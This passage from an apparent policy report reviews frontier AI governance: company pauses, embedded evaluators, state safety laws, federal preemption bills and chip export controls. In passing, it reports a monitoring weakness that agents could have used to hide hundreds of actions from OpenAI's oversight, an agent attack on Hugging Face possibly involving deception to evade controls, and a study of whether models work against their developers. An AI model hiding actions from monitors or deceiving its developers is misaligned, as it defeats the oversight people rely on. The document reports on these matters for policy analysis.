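Advocates may have had an indirect influence. OpenAI measured Astra against a danger level in its safety framework, and Anthropic says its own policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt such frameworks within months. Without that danger level, OpenAI might still have repaired its systems after the attack, but it might have been slower to treat Astra as a special case.

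Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate for a pause caused by argument. Amodei said that no specific incident or security concern had prompted it, and the policy described above did not obviously require it. Anthropic also acted alone, which marked a change in Amodei's position. Around the time Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, he and the head of Google DeepMind were suggesting that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

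Several things had changed in between. Anthropic's researchers had warned publicly of extinction, and many of its staff had signed the employees' letter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company once considered its closest ally. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into the industry, and Democrats had won Congress. Anthropic could also afford a delay more easily. Its shares had begun trading on 19 November, so it already had the money from the offering, and an announcement 11 days later could no longer lower the offering price. The shares rose on the news.

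More than one of these explanations may be true, and nobody outside the company can tell which mattered most. If the main cause was conviction, the advocate who held it was also the chief executive. Campaigners with the same arguments but no authority over a training run had been asking for a pause since 2023.

### Companies that carried on

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies in August. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position makes sense if the danger lies in particular models that their developers can recognise and fix, but it doesn't address the worry that competition gives developers a reason not to look closely.

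Elon Musk doubts that AI research will slow, and the Safety Index panel found no evidence that his company, xAI, had a meaningful safety team. The panel also reported that Mistral's leaders play down catastrophic risk and sometimes dismiss it, and that Chinese developers mostly leave the matter to their government. Developers who don't believe in the danger, or think it is someone else's responsibility, have little reason to slow down.

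Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute observes that his offer, like similar ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that everyone could verify. The offers also didn't specify what would start or end the pause. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic later in the year met none of the conditions in those offers. Companies can evidently stop some work alone for a few weeks, but they have not yet shown that they would do so for long enough to lose their place to a rival.

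### Are the evaluators at work?

In September, Amodei and Altman promised to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to keeping that promise. By mid-October, METR's team had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

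Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says SecureBio may get broader rights afterwards.

OpenAI had tried hosting outside evaluators before Amodei's essay made the idea popular. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each placed one researcher inside the company, under escort. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using,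 but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The public saw only a broad summary of their 61-page report, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had cut.

METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so in internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's two reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

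A potentially important condition bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that the company refused. Staff may also be reluctant to talk. Mikita Balesni, one of the three people OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared that their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If he is right, the evaluators will learn less from the people who know most about the models.

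## What happened to the safety bills in US states?

A company can't rewrite a law the way Anthropic rewrote its own safety promises in February 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at catastrophic AI risk. Their legislators borrowed heavily from one another, so we can trace each demand from bill to bill and see where they dropped it.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Under the version that both chambers passed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to:

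- be able to shut down the model and every copy it controlled, before training began;
- write a safety protocol, publish it with limited cuts and follow it;
- keep the model out of use, even inside the company, if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack;
- hire an independent auditor every year;
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

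Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model.

The attorney general could sue a developer for damages. If a violation had caused harm or created an imminent danger, the state could also claim up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the cost threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million.

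Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms opposed it. The state's main business group also opposed it and said it would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber (2024)).

Wiener had already weakened the bill. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes an early version that called for a "positive safety determination", a reasonable belief that a model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. The final bill required only reasonable care. In August 2024 Wiener also dropped a proposed new regulatory agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes of this kind, then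 told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the online article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, mainly because it selected models by size and cost instead of by the danger they posed. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when the model was not used in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not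 wait for a catastrophe, and promised to work with the legislature on another bill.

His point about small models is sound, but it can't fully explain the veto, because a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, though a crude threshold matters less when the duties attached to it are light. He also noted in the veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which he presumably considered as well.

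### What survived in SB 53

Governor Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Wiener's second bill, SB 53, cites the report that followed. The bill's official sponsors were all advocacy groups: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after the veto.

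GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law, which can be compared with SB 1047 clause by clause:

- **Safety protocol:** kept, but weaker. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They no longer have a general duty to take reasonable care.
- **Shutdown capability:** dropped.
- **Ban on using or releasing dangerous models:** dropped.
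- **Annual audit:** dropped. The largest developers need only disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.
- **Incident reports:** kept, with a longer deadline of 15 days and a narrower definition of an incident.
- **Whistleblower protection:** kept, but the new protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 also covered contractors and unpaid advisers.
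- **Checks on cloud customers:** dropped.
- **Damages:** dropped. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.
- **Power to change the threshold:** reduced. A state agency would have reset it every year, but now a department can only make recommendations to the legislature.
- **CalCompute, a public computing cluster:** kept, if the state pays for it.

SB 53 also added duties for large developers. They must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and they may not make false or misleading statements about those risks or about whether they follow their frameworks.

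The lost release ban would have made the most difference to Calder, the imaginary developer whose model could help someone make a lethal virus. SB 1047 would have forbidden Calder to release the model until it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level. SB 53 would let a company as large as Anthropic release the same model if its own framework allowed this and it published a summary of the finding. If the framework prohibited the release, the company could change the framework and publish a justification within 30 days. SB 53 permits changes like Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge, which came less than two months after the law took effect.

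SB 53's narrower definition of an incident might not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The attack might still qualify under a separate clause about deception, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have covered the attack more easily, because it counted unrequested behaviour by a model, or a critical failure of the model's controls, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

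SB 53's fines are also much smaller. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the state can fine a company for failing to publish a document even if nobody has been harmed. But the fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents and publish basic information, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

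### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The act had no shutdown requirement but, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people or causing $1 billion in damage. *Guide to the RAISE Act* lists maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed the same amounts for a model costing $100 million.

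Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She objected that the original version would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes came after pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

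Much of the new text came from SB 53. The amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act had originally applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendments replaced this with a test of whether the developer had revenue above $500 million, which exempts a start-up from most of the duties if it has spent $1 billion of investors' money training a model but has no revenue yet. The original test would have covered it.

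New York's law is stricter than California's on reporting, though, and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists several additions, including a requirement that developers disclose who owns them. The most important addition may be a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). California has no equivalent. The office could make the duties more specific without another vote in the legislature, and the industry could lobby it to make them easier.

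### Illinois brings back audits

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It closely follows California's SB 53 but requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that New York's law had required a single audit, but two law firms contradict this. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that the audits go significantly beyond the California and New York laws, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no similar requirement in either.

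The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets fairly strict rules on auditors' independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. This might disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic, since the two run a joint business group. Auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer may stop them from taking notes or removing documents. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, with redactions to protect trade secrets and security.

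The auditor in Illinois has a more limited task than SB 1047's auditor, who would have had to consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent catastrophe. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, chiefly whether it has followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework fully and still release something risky. He wants outside evaluators to judge whether a model is ready for release.

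TechNet, a trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without established national standards. That would be a strong objection to the audits Wisor wants. It is weaker against the ones Illinois adopted, because an auditor can check fairly objectively whether a company ran the tests it promised, at least if the promise was specific.

Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, addressed who should check AI models. SB 813 originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify models, and early versions gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence. If certification protects developers from lawsuits, they have a reason to seek the most lenient certifier, so a scheme like SB 813 would need independence rules like those in AB 1405.

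These two bills deal mainly with the people who check AI systems. The table compares the bills that place duties on frontier developers.

| Bill | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum fine | Effective date | Largest AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | 10^26 operations and $100 million training cost | Shutdown capability, safety protocol, release ban, annual audit, 72-hour incident reports | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; damages as well | None (vetoed) | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic cautiously favourable after amendments; Musk in favour |
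| RAISE Act, New York, as passed | 10^26 operations and $100 million training cost | Safety protocol, release ban, incident reports | $10 million, then $30 million | None (replaced first) | Anthropic took no official position but thought it too broad |
| SB 53, California | 10^26 operations; most duties need $500 million revenue | Published framework, 15-day incident reports, summaries of internal risk | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Anthropic endorsed; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead |
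| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus 72-hour incident reports and ownership disclosure | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it |
| SB 315, Illinois | As SB 53 | As amended RAISE Act, plus annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | OpenAI and Anthropic supported |

### Bills that failed

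Most state AI bills do not become law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 of them in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

Utah's bill was much closer to the ones that passed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed that AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew the bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The White House had told Utah legislators that it opposed the bill.

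Even modest demands can fail, as they did in Utah. Party alone doesn't seem to explain why, although Utah has a Republican governor and the three states where bills succeeded have Democratic ones. In Illinois, the House passed SB 315 unanimously and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, so Republican legislators there were willing to support rules at least as strict as Fiefia's. The president's opposition probably carries more weight in a state that his own party governs, though one withdrawn bill is weak evidence.

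Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) also failed, stalling in May. But it had the same short title and many of the same duties as SB 315, which passed soon afterwards and became law, so SB3312 is better counted as an abandoned draft than a defeat for its supporters.

### Which demands survived?

Every law that passed requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. None lets anyone outside the company block the release of a model for being too dangerous. Legislators in California and New York voted to ban such releases, but the governors of both states kept the bans from taking effect. Industry lobbying seems to have been more effective with governors than with legislatures, or the governors may have worried more than legislators about losing jobs and tax revenue.

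Companies could accept the surviving demands more easily because the leading ones already did much of what the laws require. According to SB 53, the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice. The law made this practice mandatory, including for companies that had never published a framework, and added fines for dishonesty. Advocates gained from this, but SB 1047 would have required much more.

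At first, Anthropic and OpenAI favored weaker bills. Anthropic became more supportive of SB 1047 after Wiener weakened it, and it endorsed the milder SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and later welcomed the weakened RAISE Act. But both companies then supported SB 315, which is stricter than SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

One possible reason is that a developer already complying with SB 53 would find a similar law in Illinois fairly cheap to follow, apart from the audits. Another is that OpenAI had come to see state laws as a way to shape national policy. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who works on its global affairs, told Illinois senators that aligned state laws could help to create a "de facto national direction of travel". Legislators estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that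 their laws already amount to a national standard, and a company that expects such a standard has good reason to help write it.

Neither company support nor industry opposition always decided the outcome. TechNet failed to remove the audits from SB 315. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked him to veto it.

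The laws have become stricter since SB 53, but not steadily. New York ended up with a weaker law than its legislature had passed, largely because Hochul could copy California's milder text. Illinois then started from the same text and added to it. Its law is still weaker than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and its audits will begin two years later than SB 1047's would have.

Advocates can claim more credit for these laws than for the pauses at AI companies. They sponsored SB 53 and helped shape SB 315, and there is little sign that governors or companies would have proposed either without them. SB 1047 probably helped too, although Newsom rejected it. He wrote that it had "magnified the conversation" about AI's threats, and after rejecting it he publicly committed to finding an alternative. But advocates had much less control over the final terms, and the bills became law after losing the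 parts that could have kept a finished model off the market.

### Enforcement so far

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force in 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge. In an early complaint in February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, and the two sides disagreed about what the framework meant. The dispute is a fair test of the law, because a company's duty to follow its own rules means little if it can choose the most convenient reading of them.

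Only California's attorney general can sue for a fine, and outsiders will often lack the evidence to urge the office to do so. The law exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblowers' reports from public records requests, so nobody outside government can tell whether a year with no publicly known incidents reflects safe models, poor monitoring or companies that failed to report. From January 2027, California must publish anonymised summaries of the incidents and whistleblower reports that officials have reviewed, which should at least show whether companies are reporting anything.

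## What happened to safety rules in Washington?

Congress has passed no law that makes AI developers guard against catastrophe, so the state laws are the main binding rules the United States has. Congress could override them through preemption, the principle that a valid federal law prevails over conflicting state laws. A federal law could set a ceiling, which would bar states from requiring more of developers than it does, or a floor, which would let stricter state laws stand.

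The fight in Washington has centered on preemption because a federal ceiling on state rules could come with strong federal duties, weak ones or none. The companies' main request, a single national rulebook, could therefore leave advocates with weaker safeguards than they have now.

### Attempts to override the states

The first attempt came in 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed taking federal funding from states that enforced their own AI laws during the next ten years. The proposal offered advocates nothing in return. The House passed a version of this moratorium, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

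The question was less settled than the margin suggested. By September, Cruz was calling his idea "not at all dead", according to Butler's (2025) *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which opposes preemption. Republicans then failed a second time to attach preemption to an unrelated bill, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

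Advocates worried about catastrophe can't claim much of the credit for the 99 votes either. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican whose amendment removed the moratorium, proposed a preemption bill of her own in March 2026. It combined preemption with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). She apparently objected to the moratorium mainly because it put nothing in place of the state laws it would have overridden.

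President Trump meanwhile tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging those laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Butler argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and he is right that an order like this can't cancel one by itself, because only Congress or a court can do that.

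But a lawsuit can lead a state to change a law before any judge rules on it. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder law. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a White House letter calling Doug Fiefia's bill "unfixable" helped stop it, although a House committee approved it without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This pressure did not stop Illinois from passing the strictest of the three frontier laws seven months after the order.

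In March 2026 the White House released a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Congress would override state laws that "impose undue burdens", but states could still enforce general laws, protect children, decide where data centres go and control their own use of AI. Lennett reports that the framework opposed any new federal body to regulate AI and relied on existing agencies and industry standards. According to AP's summary, its requests to Congress covered children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, but not catastrophic risk.

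### What the FRONTIER Act would do

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would impose binding federal duties on frontier developers in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Two technology trade groups supported it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the freeze a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

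Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It places more duties on larger developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and each group in the table must also meet the duties of the groups above it.

| Developer | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a risk report with each new model; report serious incidents |
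| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards; have an annual audit of compliance; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Have a licensed outside organisation assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

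This is stronger than any of the state laws in several ways. The government would set minimum standards for safety frameworks, which companies now write as they please. Outsiders would judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough, as well as whether the developers followed their own rules. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

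The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. If Calder counted as large, it would have to report its virus result, and the secretary could stop the release, which no state official has the power to do.

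The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a loose standard for mitigation, which only has to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion, could pass if assessors expected $20 billion of benefits. Officials could also raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, although developers keep getting more ability out of fewer operations. The power to stop a model would belong to a cabinet member serving a president who opposes slowing AI down.

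Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, and Trahan's summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. An advocate might accept that in return for a federal power to stop a release, but Congress would then have to update the rules itself as the technology changed, and it has not yet passed the first version.

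Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the bill, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems after the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no progress by September beyond referral to two committees.

On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that set a minimum standard instead of a maximum. It would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

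The election looks like the immediate cause of her change, though earlier objections from advocates and state legislators probably determined what she changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation had run advertisements in Massachusetts in June urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws, and 203 state legislators had signed a letter against the three-year freeze. She still kept a ceiling in July, then dropped it 16 days after Democrats won the House, where her party will no longer need Republican votes to pass a bill.

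A floor would still cause arguments over which state laws are more protective. For example, a state might demand incident reports within 24 hours but exempt companies that federal law covers. Companies would also still have to follow several sets of rules. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told a panel on 1 December that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, Keith reports. The case for one national rule is better for frontier safety than for most other AI issues, provided the rule is strong.

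### The White House accord

While the bill was pending, the administration obtained promises from the companies. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. AP later named Sam Altman as OpenAI's signatory. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

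The accord is one page long. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models promises to:

1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they don't hack into other systems;
2. have an internal team check that these controls work;
3. have an outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing the controls and making sure that someone fixes any problems.

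Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding because it is voluntary and sets no penalty. It also creates no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. The four promises do not include publishing the results.

Companies made similar commitments to the White House in 2023 and kept them unevenly. The accord leaves room for a law, since the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's view prevails in the White House, the accord could become a reason not to legislate.

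### The case against binding rules

A defender of the administration could argue that no test can yet show that a frontier model is safe, so a law passed now would make today's guesses legally binding, and Congress might take years to correct them. Companies can repair their controls in days, and they promised outside audits within three months of the Hugging Face attack, faster than any bill moved. If they break that promise, Congress can still act, and the government can intervene in the meantime, as the Commerce Department did in June when it made Anthropic suspend Fable 5. Binding rules would also slow American companies but not Chinese ones, and if states write them, Californian legislators will in effect govern companies and customers across the country.

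This is a good argument against detailed technical requirements. It is much weaker against duties to publish test results, report incidents and let auditors in, because regulators can ask companies what their tests found without knowing which test is right. It also doesn't address companies that would lose money by being careful. The complaint about fifty sets of rules supports a strict federal law as much as a lax one, and it describes frontier safety poorly, since New York and Illinois copied most of their text from California.

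The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that around $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the cost of three laws that apply to a handful of developers.

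### What is on the table now

In January Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but they have no agreed plan. AP reported on 4 December that there was no consensus on preemption or on which ideas could reach a final bill. The table shows the main proposals besides Trahan's, mostly as listed in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

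| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | The National Security Agency reviews powerful models before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Developers must be able to shut their systems down, and the government can order a shutdown after certain catastrophes |
| Senate shutdown bill | John Kennedy (Republican) | Developers must have a "kill switch", which they alone control |
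| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ro Khanna (Democrat) | No models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | A pause until a federal agency exists, and a permanent ban on superintelligence |

Gottheimer's reviews would be mandatory, whereas an executive order that Trump signed in June lets developers choose whether to give the government early access. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An agency with too few reviewers could let dangerous models through because it ran out of time.

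Wiener's SB 1047 contained a shutdown requirement. No state law has one now, but the idea attracts members of both parties in Congress. In September Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for such a requirement, a shortcut that any single senator can block. He thought a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and unlikely soon after it (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). A kill switch is popular partly because it is such a modest requirement. It works only on copies that the developer controls, and only if somebody notices the problem in time.

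Democrats also disagree about who should write the bills. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work on AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said what he prefers. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a special panel by October, and some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their authority. A new committee could settle conflicts between bills that now go to several panels. But if the existing committees kept their powers, bills could stall in the new committee too.

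### Chip controls in the defence bill

Export controls have got further than any of these proposals. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put three measures into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips in foreign data centres.
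- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of tracking their location or checking inventories.
- The MATCH Act would further limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including sales by Dutch and Japanese companies.

None of this was law on 4 December, because both chambers still had to vote on the final bill and Trump had to sign it. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

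A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had a milder measure removed from the same annual bill. In January a House committee approved the OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2. Support for these measures came far more from fear of China than from fear of losing control of AI.

A former congressman argues against them in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He expects the same to happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year before. His warning is reasonable, though China has its own reasons to want independence from American suppliers. His other objection, that chip tracking may not be feasible, looks weaker now that Nvidia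 has announced it will require some foreign customers to use tracking software.

The tracking rule may be the most useful of the three measures for advocates who want a treaty, because it would help inspectors find the chips.

### Why it is easier to stop a law than to pass one

Opponents of a bill have several chances to stop it. A committee chair can decline to schedule a vote. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. The president can then veto the bill, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override.

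Even popular bills fail this way. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to make large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they require. Senate Democrats then blocked it, although the vote was 57 to 43 in favour, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A bill with an 80% chance at each of five stages (two committees, two floor votes and the president's desk) has about a one in three chance of becoming law.

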